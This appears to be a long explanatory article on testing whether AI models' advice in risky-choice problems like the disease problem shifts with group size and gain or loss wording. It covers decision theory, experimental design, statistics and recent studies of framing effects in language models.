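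A general dislike of risk can justify always recommending the sure option in the disease problem, but not switching to it when the group becomes large. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a choice between 30 units of some good, such as years of healthy life, and an even chance of 100 units or none. Most people would think it permissible to take the 30, even if every unit is worth the same to the person choosing and the gamble gives 50 on average. Some decision theories allow this by giving more weight to bad outcomes. In one developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person might square the probability of a good result. The gamble in the disease problem is then worth N/9 lives, against N/3 for the sure option, so the sure option is better at every N.

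### When the group is all of humanity

The case for treating one number differently is strongest when N includes everyone alive. Under the sure option, a third of humanity survives and can have descendants. The gamble has a two-in-three chance of ending humanity. Let F be the expected value of the future lives that depend on somebody surviving, measured in present lives. If a third of humanity is enough to secure that future, the sure option is worth N/3 + F and the gamble is worth (N + F)/3. The sure option is better by 2F/3, which could be enormous. So the options in the 6-billion version used by Wang, Simons and Brédart are equal only if the reader ignores future generations.

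A risk to all of humanity can call for different advice because nobody might be left. If the risk were to half of humanity, billions of people outside the group would still be there to carry on. Similar reasoning can apply to very small groups, for example if the six people at risk are the last speakers of a language.

The argument assumes that the future is worth having, and Pettigrew shows how a strong aversion to risk can undermine its conclusion. He criticizes longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. In his model, a long happy future, worth 10^19 years of extremely happy life, has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An equally long future of misery, as bad as the happy one is good, has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1 in 100, and nearly all the remaining probability goes to a future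 that is good but not great.

A donor in this model can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. The happy future gains more probability than the miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion happy life-years on average. By comparison, saving 100 young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 life-years.

Squaring the probabilities of good results, as before, reverses this. The weight on the happy future falls to 1 in 10 billion, while the weight on the miserable one doubles to 2 in 10 million. The danger of misery now outweighs the chance of happiness, so the best donation in the model is one that makes extinction more likely. But this result depends heavily on the probability of misery. If that probability is 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, preventing extinction is again the better choice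 under the same cautious rule.

Many readers will take Pettigrew's conclusion as proof that one of the starting assumptions is wrong, and he doesn't say which conclusion they should draw. But his argument does show that an adviser told to "be more careful when more is at stake" also has to decide which outcome to be careful about.

### A test for changes in advice

An adviser can justify different advice for larger and smaller groups by naming something else that changes with group size, such as whether people face separate risks, whether anyone outside the group would carry on its way of life, or how much the adviser knows about each person. That feature has to affect the outcomes or the evidence about them, and it has to favour the option the adviser recommends. If the group size changes but the feature doesn't, the advice should stay the same.

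Suppose an AI model recommends the sure option for 6,000 people because "we can't risk losing everyone", and the gamble for six because "everyone deserves a chance". Each reason applies equally well to the other group, so the pair of answers fails the test. A relevant reason would be that the 6,000 are a whole town whose survivors could rebuild it, but the model would have to state this as an assumption, because it isn't part of the disease problem.

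The wishes of the people at risk can matter too. Pettigrew considers the view that a moral choice should reflect the attitudes to risk of the population it affects. If six relatives would rather live or die together, an adviser has a reason to recommend the gamble for them. A village of 600 that voted for the gamble would give the adviser the same reason. But the adviser can't assume that six strangers share this wish just because there are six of them.

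Indifference between the options is a weaker defence of advice that changes with group size. An adviser who sees a tie and picks at random should choose the sure option about equally often at every N, so a steady trend with group size needs another explanation. Someone could deliberately use N to break ties, and this would lose no lives on average. Making one option slightly better tests whether that is what the adviser is doing. If the adviser still chooses 1,900 certain survivors over a gamble that saves 2,000 on average, but makes the opposite choice when every number is a hundred times smaller, group size is affecting its choices even when the options aren't tied.

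## How to test whether an AI system's advice depends on group size

Because other differences between groups can justify different advice, a test has to change the number and hold everything else still, and most of that work lies in writing the question. Here is one for 6,000 people, in gain wording:

> A toxic leak has exposed a group of 6,000 people, and all of them will die without treatment. There is time for only one of two treatments. With treatment A, 2,000 people will live. With treatment B, there is a one-in-three chance that all 6,000 people will live and a two-in-three chance that nobody will. A single chance event decides the result of treatment B for the whole group. Which treatment do you recommend?

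The six-person version changes 6,000 to 6 and 2,000 to 2 and keeps every other word the same. The sentence about a single chance event makes the risk shared, so a model can't assume a separate draw for each person. The text says "a group" because that is believable at every size, unlike a family of 6,000 or a city of 6. Switching from "family" to "city" would also add a second difference between the versions, as would extra background for the larger groups. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that more detailed prompts raised models' resistance to one bias by up to 14.9 percent and lowered their resistance to another by up to 8.8 percent.

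In the loss version, 4,000 people will die with treatment A, and treatment B has a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 6,000 will. Two wordings and five group sizes (6, 60, 600, 6,000 and 60,000) make ten cells. In half of each cell's runs, the gamble comes first and is labeled A.

Each cell also needs paraphrases, because the exact wording can affect the results a lot. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models several choices in an original wording and two paraphrases. The framing gap varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Their study is the closest template for a group-size test, although its groups always had 600 members.

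Every run should start a new conversation, since earlier answers in a conversation could influence later ones. Testers should randomize the order of group sizes across runs, because companies sometimes update the models they host, and an update halfway through could otherwise look like an effect of group size.

A control version rewords the sure option as "exactly 2,000 people will live and exactly 4,000 will die" and states both survivors and deaths for each result of the gamble. The word "exactly" prevents 2,000 from being read as "at least 2,000". Because both survivors and deaths are stated, any remaining group-size effect can't depend on mentioning only one of them. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tried a similar remedy with probabilities. Replacing a chance of success with the matching chance of failure changed the type of recommendation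 in 34 percent of comparisons, but in only 7 percent when the question stated both chances.

A second control could use 6 or 6,000 crates instead of people, to check whether an effect depends on lives being at stake. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) describes a more drastic version, which removes the story and gives the model only a mathematical expression of the decision.

### Three quantities and a regression

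Let *p*gain(N) and *p*loss(N) be the shares of sure choices under each wording. The test has three results to report:

- The group-size effect under gain wording is *p*gain(6,000) − *p*gain(6), and the effect under loss wording is the same difference for *p*loss.
- The framing gap at each size is *G*(N) = *p*gain(N) − *p*loss(N).
- The interaction is *G*(6,000) − *G*(6), the amount by which the gap grows or shrinks. It also equals the group-size effect under gain wording minus the one under loss wording.

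Suppose a tester does 30 runs for every combination of five sizes, two wordings, two orders and three paraphrases. That makes 1,800 runs per model, or 180 in each cell. The results below are invented:

| | N = 6 | N = 6,000 | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure choices, gain wording | 70% | 95% | +25 | 18 to 32 |
| Sure choices, loss wording | 40% | 45% | +5 | −5 to 15 |
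| Framing gap | 30 points | 50 points | +20 | 7 to 33 |

The interval for the interaction comes from the random variation in all four cells. Each cell contributes *p*(1 − *p*)/180, so the standard error is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 180] ≈ 0.064.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points on either side of 20. Under gain wording, the invented model clearly recommends the sure option more often for the larger group. Under loss wording, the result is inconclusive. To claim no effect, a tester needs to state beforehand how small an effect would be negligible, then show that the whole interval lies inside that range. Chandramouli and Gernand used a limit of 10 points for framing gaps, and an interval of −5 to 15 extends beyond that limit.

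The table uses only two of the five sizes. A logistic regression uses all of them:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*L* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*LW*

Here *p* is the probability of a sure choice, *L* is log₁₀(N/600), and *W* is 0 for gain wording and 1 for loss wording. Dividing N by 600 makes *b*₂ the effect of loss wording in a group of 600. For each tenfold increase in N, the log odds of a sure choice change by *b*₁ under gain wording and by *b*₁ + *b*₃ under loss wording. If the invented results followed this formula exactly, *b*₁ would be 0.70 and *b*₃ would be −0.63. The odds of a sure choice would then double with each tenfold increase under gain wording and rise by about 7 percent under loss wording. Further terms can account for option order and paraphrase.

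The formula assumes a steady change with each tenfold increase in group size, but most of the change among Wang's students came between 60 and 600. It is therefore worth fitting a separate value for each size as well.

The choice between percentage points and log odds can also determine whether an interaction appears. If the change in log odds had been the same under loss wording as under gain wording, the share of sure choices under loss wording would have risen from 40 to 84 percent. The regression would then show no interaction, even though the framing gap would have shrunk from 30 points to 11. A tester should report both measures and decide in advance which one answers the question. Percentages are easier to interpret for someone relying on the advice.

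Another problem is that if a model takes the sure option every time at N = 6, its share of sure choices cannot rise for larger groups. This is a realistic worry because the models Chandramouli and Gernand tested took the safe option at least 96 percent of the time under gain wording when they could read extra information before choosing. A good remedy is to raise the gamble's chance of success in steps, from one in three to 40 percent, 50 percent and so on, with the same steps at every group size. A model that switches to the gamble at 40 percent for 6 people but only at 60 percent for 6,000 has a group-size effect, even if it always takes the sure option in the original problem.

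### Why 1,800 runs of one story are not enough

The 13-point margin accounts for random variation in repeated answers to the same few prompts, but not for differences between stories. A model that becomes cautious about a large toxic leak may not do so about a flood or a mine collapse. People's attitudes to risk also vary with the story. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* cites a study by Hermanns and Kokot (2023) in which participants from seven European countries were more risk-averse about a health problem than about an equivalent problem involving a bomb.

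Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the true interaction varies between stories with a standard deviation of 15 points. The result from one story then estimates the average over all such stories with a margin of about 32 points, and extra runs of that story would hardly reduce it. Spreading the same 1,800 runs over ten stories cuts the margin to about 16 points. A tester with only one story can't calculate the 32-point margin, because the data don't show how much stories differ. Zhang and colleagues account for differences between scenarios by resampling whole scenarios, not single answers, when they compute their intervals.

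In *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making*, Saeedi, Goodarzi and Canbaz (2024) based their framing test on a single story, as many early studies did. They asked three models from 2024 whether they would support a medicine that would save 300 of 800 patients, or one that would kill 500 of 800, and repeated each experiment 150 times. The models gave contradictory answers in 57, 74 and 85 percent of cases. But the repetition makes these figures precise only for this one medicine, and the two descriptions aren't equivalent, because a medicine that kills 500 patients causes their deaths, while one that saves 300 may just fail to help the rest.

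### Problems the model has already read about

The disease problem appears in many textbooks, so a language model was probably trained on both the problem and its usual result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested what difference this can make, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The framing gap was 2 points when the prompt presented the problem as a routine task and 62 points when it named the experiment.

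Simple recall of the published percentages doesn't explain the jump, because naming the experiment produced an even larger gap of 79 points in a newly invented story about something else. The model may have learned what framing experiments generally are supposed to find. The result without the name is hard to interpret because the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings. Bose also used only one model and one story of each kind, and didn't test whether a model reacts the same way when it recognises an experiment that nobody has named.

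In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested many models' familiarity with four well-known psychological questionnaires. They hid a key word in each item, and GPT-5 supplied it 79 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 33 percent. The models were also very good at naming the trait each item measures, but this is weaker evidence of memory, since anyone can guess what "I worry about things" is about. When models had to reproduce items from memory, the average answer was no closer to the original than a general description of the trait would have been, though GPT-5 came much closer. So exposure to a test doesn't guarantee that a model has memorised it, and the risk of memorisation seems higher for more capable models.

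The textbook framing problem uses a group of 600 people, so a model could repeat the textbook answer at 600 and work out its own answer at every other size. Its answer at 600 would then stand out from the rest instead of fitting a trend, and a tester who compared only 600 with 6,000 would mistake the difference for a group-size effect. Repeating the test with 9, 90, 900, 9,000 and 90,000 people would expose the problem. The prompts should use new stories and leave out words such as "framing" and "experiment".

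### Labels, order and format

Some answers depend more on the position of the options than on their content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study that asked models whom a self-driving car should spare. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", one small model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. The larger Llama 3.1 70B changed 20 percent of its answers after the same edit. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, so a test should also measure how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found such changes in 7 percent of comparisons.

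Oh and Demberg also found that the original study had not balanced the order of its options. In scenarios that compared larger and smaller groups, the option that spared more people was Case 1 about three times out of four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor saving more lives.

Showing the options equally often in both orders prevents this error. A model that always answers "A" then chooses the sure option half the time at every N and shows no group-size effect. But balancing doesn't remove every distortion. If a model answers "A" regardless of the content in 40 percent of runs, a true 25-point effect shrinks to 15 points. If it does so only at the largest sizes, a true share of sure choices of 95 percent at every N appears to fall to 77 percent at those sizes. Reporting the share of "A" answers at each N would reveal both problems.

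### When the model doesn't choose

A model might also answer that it can't choose between options that both involve people dying. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but their analysis, like the study they re-examined, had to leave such responses out. In a group-size test, leaving them out can create an effect. Suppose that in 100 runs at N = 6, a model recommends the sure option 60 times and the gamble 40 times. In 100 runs at N = 6,000, it recommends the sure option 45 times and the gamble 15 times, and declines to choose 40 times. Among the runs in which the model chose, the share recommending the sure option rises from 60 to 75 percent, although the model recommended that option less often.

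The remedy is to count how often the model chooses the sure option, chooses the gamble or makes no choice at each group size. The "no choice" count should be split into refusals, answers of "uncertain" and unreadable replies. Bose's software at first counted refusals as unreadable replies because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. After correcting this, Bose found that refusal rates in another experiment, on dividing points between groups, ranged from 0 to 24 percent depending on the wording and on the personality the prompt assigned to the model.

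Allowing "uncertain" as an answer can change the findings considerably. Zhang and colleagues found that 98 percent of the changes in advice were to or from "uncertain". A test that forces a choice between A and B would miss these changes or record them as something else.

A forced choice is also a different question from a request for advice, and even closely related questions can get conflicting answers. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) compares two versions of the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves some people but kills others. Some models judged the diversion permissible but didn't choose it, and others chose it despite judging it impermissible. Models can also agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) mentions models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

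A thorough test would run the same problems three times, once with a forced choice, once with "uncertain" allowed, and once with a request for free advice. Human raters would have to decide which option each piece of free advice favours, with the numbers blacked out so that they don't know the group size. The raters will probably disagree about some replies. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three people rated how directive the models' advice was, and their agreement was only moderate.

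### Are a model's risk attitudes real?

A broader objection is that models may have no stable attitude to risk for such a test to measure. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a set of personality and risk measures. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", but models that agreed more with the first kind of statement also tended to agree more with the second. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models on the personality measures to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people.

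These are shares of the differences between models, not of each answer, and they would be high partly because the models' estimated traits were all close to the middle. The habit was weaker in proprietary models than in open-weight ones. It was stronger on the risk measures than on the personality scales, so switching from questionnaires to choices between gambles doesn't avoid it.

The finding is a serious problem for a claim such as "this model is risk-averse", especially if the test always shows the sure option first. It is less of a problem for a group-size effect, which compares the same model's answers at different group sizes. A tendency to choose the first option cancels out if it is equally strong at every size and the test balances the order. The test can then show how the model's answers to these questions change with N. Only quite different tasks could show whether this pattern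 reflects a general disposition.

### A fair comparison with people

To compare a model with people, a researcher needs to give both the same stories, numbers, wordings and answer options, including "uncertain" if the model had it. If the model gives a recommendation, people should also give one, instead of imagining that they are in charge. Each person should see only one group size and one wording, chosen at random, just as each model run is a new conversation. Chandramouli and Gernand surveyed 198 students alongside their models, but the students saw the gain stories first and the loss stories later, on different topics, so the researchers don't directly compare the sizes of the gaps.

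The test needs a new sample of people, because the old percentages for Wang's students and the Japanese public come from people who read different texts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 14-point difference found between 6 and 600 people in the Japanese web survey, the new sample needs about 180 people at each size for one wording. All ten cells would need 1,800 people.

The invented example also has 1,800 runs, but 1,800 runs of one model are not equivalent to 1,800 respondents. If 70 percent of people choose the sure option, the other 30 percent prefer the gamble, and each person might give the same answer tomorrow. If a model chooses the sure option in 70 percent of runs, one system is giving different advice to users who asked the same question. Because the percentages can match for these different reasons, the fairest comparison is between how much the people's percentage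 and the model's percentage change from one group size to another. A researcher would have to ask the same people again some weeks later to find out how consistent each person is.

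## How gain and loss wording changes AI advice when the group stays the same

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams gave language models the same risky choice in different words and counted how often the answer changed. None of them varied the size of the group, so their results show how much wording can change AI advice, but not whether the effect is larger for 6,000 people than for 6.

An earlier medical experiment published in *NEJM AI* found the same effect. Language models recommended surgery in 75 percent of cases when the question gave outcomes as survival rates, and in 12 percent when it gave them as death rates. The later work covers more models and stories, and tests whether extra information or longer reasoning makes the wording matter less.

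### Six models and 600 at risk

Chandramouli and Gernand stayed closest to the disease problem. Their four stories concern an outbreak threatening 600 people, a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm approaching 600 units of city equipment and a wildfire near 600 hectares of forest. Each story is told in both gain and loss wording, and in each the sure option saves a third while the gamble saves everything or nothing. In the outbreak and storm stories, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so the two options are equal on average. In the other two, its chance is "between 10% and 50%". At the middle of that range, 30%, the gamble saves 180 out of 600 on average, compared with 200 for the sure option, so choosing the sure option in those stories doesn't necessarily indicate risk aversion.

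The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. All six answered directly (the researchers switched off Gemini's thinking step). Seven information cards covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. Depending on the run, a model could read none of them before it chose, or as many as two, three or four. The last four columns give the framing gap in percentage points:

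| Model | Sure choices with no cards, gain / loss | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

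With no cards, every model took the sure option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. Four of the six gaps between the wordings are larger than the students' gap of 50 points, which was itself unusually wide. Only one of the four stories is about lives, so the gaps mostly reflect choices about money, equipment and trees.

With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps are smaller than the same model's gap without them. Part of the drop between 0 and 2 cards may come from a change in the prompt, which added a step where the model picked cards and read them before answering. The format stayed the same between 2 and 4 cards, and the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

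A bigger problem is that most of the cards count against the gamble. In the outbreak story, for example, they warn that the gamble takes about two weeks to work and has unknown side effects if extended to all 600 people. The models already took the sure option almost every time under gain wording, so these warnings could change answers only under loss wording. They would raise the share of sure choices there, which would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if a model were as sensitive to wording as before. A fair test would need cards with equally good points for each option.

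Some of the cards also restate the outcomes in the other wording. The "Benefits" card gives the number each option saves, and the "Worst case" card gives the number it fails to save. GPT-4o-mini opened the "Benefits" card in 86 percent of its four-card runs and the "Worst case" card in 95 percent, yet its gap was still 66 points. For this model at least, reading both descriptions did not remove the gap while the options themselves stayed in one wording.

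In the outbreak story, with cards available, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in only 66 of 90 runs, and GPT-4o in 59 of 90, when the question said that 400 people "will die for certain". In every other version of every story, both models chose it at least 96 percent of the time. The models may have matched the question to a textbook problem, or the explicit mention of deaths may have steered them away from the sure option. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation. An average over the four stories would have hidden this result, even though the outbreak is the only story about human lives and the one a group-size test would use.

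The study of 198 students allows only a rough comparison. When students opened no more than one card, they took the sure option in 69 percent of the gain decisions and 49 percent of the loss decisions. When they opened all four, they took it in 67 and 61 percent. The students chose how many cards to open, so the difference could be smaller after four cards because more careful people read more, or because tired people read less in the later, loss-worded stories.

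### When loss wording makes advice more cautious

Zhang and colleagues asked for advice on decisions about the user's own life. In a typical prompt, the user is considering a treatment for a chronic condition. One version says there is a 60 percent chance it will lead to a positive health outcome, and another says there is a 40 percent chance it will not. The model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rates the risk from 1 to 5. The test set, FrameBench-HPS, contains 240 such situations in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal matters. Each appears with four chances of success (20, 40, 60 and 80 percent) and three wordings, one of them neutral, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

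Changing from gain to loss wording changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 matched groups, or 32.4 percent. Only 42 groups (0.63 percent) went all the way from "yes" to "no" or back. The seven models differed a lot:

| Model | Recommendation changed | Direct yes-no reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
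| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

When the answer changed, loss wording usually made the model less willing to recommend the step. In 1,301 groups the answer went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92 percent of all changes.

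This is the opposite of what loss wording does in the disease problem, where it pushes people and models towards the gamble. The effects differ because the disease problem presents both options as losses, and a certain loss of 400 lives is hard to accept. The questions of Zhang and colleagues describe only the risky step, so loss wording draws attention to its chance of failure, while the alternative of doing nothing stays in the background. Psychologists call the wording in the disease problem risky-choice framing. The advice questions are closer to attribute framing, which describes a feature of a single thing as good or bad.

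Loss wording can make AI advice bolder or more cautious, depending on the question. A patient who asks whether to try a treatment with a 40 percent failure rate is likely to get more cautious advice than one who asks about a 60 percent success rate. But when a health official asks a conversational model to choose between two programmes, the model is likely to recommend the gamble more often if both are described by the number of deaths rather than the number of lives saved.

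The wording also affects how the advice reads. Three people rated 140 pairs of replies on a five-point scale without knowing which wording had produced each reply. They judged that replies to loss wording presented the step as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 for gain wording) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). Loss wording raised the models' own risk scores most when success was unlikely, by 0.54 points at a 20 percent chance compared with 0.11 points at 80 percent.

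The effect persisted when Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the situations in a more conversational style and put them to three of the models, so a rigid template didn't cause it. The rates for individual models were less stable than the overall result. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14 percent of these comparisons, well below its rate in the full test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 32 percent. This test differed from the full one in its situations as well as its style, so it isn't clear why the rates shifted, but the shifts make any ranking of the models doubtful.

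### Do reasoning models ignore the wording?

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion about some models. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans three pairs of options with plain numerical payoffs. One choice was between an 80 percent chance of gaining 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version put "Lose" in front of the same numbers.

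The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, generally chose the option with the higher expected payoff, and their choices hardly changed between gains and losses. The choices of the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, depended on whether the numbers were gains or losses, the order of the options and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. The switch between gains and losses also affected these models more than it affected the human participants.

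This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, where GPT-5 changed its recommendation in a third of cases. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 can't fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the stable group in one and changed 33 percent of its recommendations in the other.

The two studies used very different tasks. In the one by Ge and colleagues, the options differ in average value. An 80 percent chance of gaining 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, which is better than a certain 3,500, and an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 is worse on average than a certain loss of 3,500. A model that calculates these averages has a clear answer each time. It can't do the same for the patient with a chronic condition, because the question doesn't say how good the good outcome is or what happens otherwise. Training in mathematics helps with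 the first task but offers little help with the second.

Nor is the loss version of Ge and colleagues a rewording of the gain version. Gaining 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, unlike "200 saved" and "400 die" in a group of 600. Their measure of frame consistency reflects this. If *g* is the share of answers that choose the gamble when the payoffs are gains and *l* is the share when they are losses, the score for one pair is

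1 − |*g* − (1 − *l*)|.

A score of 1 means full consistency. The formula rewards switching, as these examples for the 5,000 pair show:

| Behaviour | *g* | *l* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Mostly avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
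| Always picks the first option listed (here the gamble) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The second row is the pattern that prospect theory predicts for people, and it gets a perfect score, so the measure can't show that people were less affected by framing in the usual sense. In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted, people's choices between losses were also close to random, which by itself keeps the score from falling very low. The last row matters for the conversational models, which had a strong tendency to follow the order of the options. If the score is calculated separately for each order, as the formula implies, this tendency counts as sensitivity to framing.

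The apparent conflict is larger because Zhang and colleagues let models answer "uncertain," while Ge and colleagues made them pick A or B. If Zhang and colleagues had counted only switches between "yes" and "no," GPT-5 would have changed its advice in 1.5 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2 percent, and both would have looked stable. They might still be unstable under a forced choice, because a model that moved from "uncertain" to "no" might have said "no" both times, or it might have said "yes" the first time.

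Settings probably matter less. Zhang and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for every model but no reasoning-effort setting for GPT-5, so it may have reasoned only briefly. A tighter output limit can't explain the less stable answers, because Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,500 tokens (word fragments) and Ge and colleagues only 1,024. Random variation explains some of the changes, since Ge and colleagues averaged ten runs of each question, while most of the results of Zhang and colleagues come from a single run. GPT-5 wasn't one of the three models tested for this variation, but its rate of random changes would have to be several times the 7 percent found in those models to explain a rate of 33 percent.

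The most plausible reading is that reasoning models give stable advice when arithmetic determines the answer and much less stable advice when it doesn't. Arithmetic doesn't determine the choice between a sure rescue and a gamble that saves the same number of people on average. Running both sets of questions on one reasoning model, with the same settings and the same three possible answers, would test this reading directly.

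### The same odds in different stories

There is already some evidence on how reasoning models choose between options with equal average payoffs. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested five models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. They chose between 0.5 points for certain, a 50 percent chance of 1 point, and a 25 percent chance of 2 points, all worth half a point on average. Each model answered every version of the question 25 times.

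The odds never changed, but the stories did. In one, a coach picks tactics for the last two minutes of a championship game. In others, a professional considers a career change, a chief executive weighs a merger, or a national leader responds to a rival state. The table pools the five models:

| Story | Sure option, gain version | Sure option, loss version | Framing gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
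| Championship game | 89% | 8% | +81 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | +42 |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% | +30 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | +15 |
| Company merger | 62% | 66% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −46 |

Reasoning did not clearly reduce the effect of wording. In the championship game, the average shift towards risk was 1.64 for o3 and 1.68 for Claude with thinking, compared with 1.84 for GPT-4o and 1.40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a scale from 0 (the safest option) to 2 (the riskiest). In the border dispute, Claude shifted by 0.64 without thinking and 0.56 with it.

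Calculating expected values didn't remove the effect either. In the geopolitical stories, o3 did so about 85 percent of the time. In two of its answers, one to a loss version and one to a gain version, it noted that all three options had the same expected value. It then chose to send in forces in the loss version because negotiating would reward the other side's incursion, and chose negotiation in the gain version because the gain was guaranteed. When the expected values are equal, a model has to choose on some other basis, which it can find in the story.

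But Payne's gain and loss versions differ in more than their wording. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied, so a guaranteed half-point lead is valuable. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so slightly reducing the deficit is almost worthless. A good coach would play differently in these two games. The career story has a similar flaw, because a guaranteed job is worth more in an industry with widespread layoffs. The very large gaps, in both directions, therefore reflect both framing and sensible reactions to different facts. The experiment is better evidence that models can give the story more weight than the odds than that a change of wording alone affects their choices.

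To remove the stories, Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same decisions in mathematical notation. The framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o reported indifference in 98 percent of its answers and o3 in all of them. In the published answers, o3 treats the value of an outcome as its number of points, and on that assumption indifference is the only correct answer. When the prompt forced a choice, both models took the certain option every time, under both framings. These two models therefore seem to default to the certain option when the averages are equal and nothing else distinguishes the options. In a group-size test with a forced choice, the same default could lead them to choose the certain option at every group size.

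### Making advice depend less on the wording

The simplest remedy is to change the question, as Zhang and colleagues did by stating both chances. This lowered the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the same as the rate when an identical prompt was repeated.

That result isn't very surprising, because the rewriting gives the gain and loss versions the same probability sentence and so removes the difference in framing. The remaining 6.7 percent is random variation. The test confirms that identical questions get nearly identical answers, but it doesn't show how a model would respond if the two chances came in the opposite order, or if a user mentioned both and emphasized the failures.

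For a choice between two programmes, stating both survivors and deaths for every outcome is still a good practical measure. It follows the first of Kahneman and Tversky's two routes to consistency, which was to translate every problem into a standard form. A company's software could do this before the question reaches the model, but it would need the size of the group to calculate whichever number the user left out.

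Zhang and colleagues had less success when they told the models to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. The rate of changes fell only to 22.8 percent. They also point out that consistent advice isn't necessarily good. For example, a model that answered "uncertain" to everything would never change its recommendation.

Training might also make advice less sensitive to wording. Ge and colleagues compared open models with and without training for mathematical reasoning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The mathematical versions came much closer to picking the higher expected payoff when the question stated the odds. Intermediate versions of another model family, Olmo 3, suggest that most of the difference arises early in this training, when the model learns from worked examples, and that later stages add little. These results cover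 only questions with a calculable answer, and the researchers did not train any model to give the same advice under two descriptions of one outcome.

Some researchers try to change the model's internal calculations instead. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a test called FRAGILE from more than 24,000 moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, each with two options. They varied the values a description appeals to, whether it stresses short-term or long-term consequences, and how vivid it is, but did not use gain and loss wording. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, changed their decisions in 28.6 percent of cases on average.

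Much of that figure is ordinary instability, since plain paraphrases with no intended framing changed about 18 percent of decisions, on a simple average of the published rates. Appeals to values changed 36 to 47 percent of decisions, compared with 18 to 22 percent for paraphrases. Vivid language changed no more decisions than paraphrases did. Hwang and colleagues also designed each description to push against the model's original choice, so a neutral user would probably change its decisions less often.

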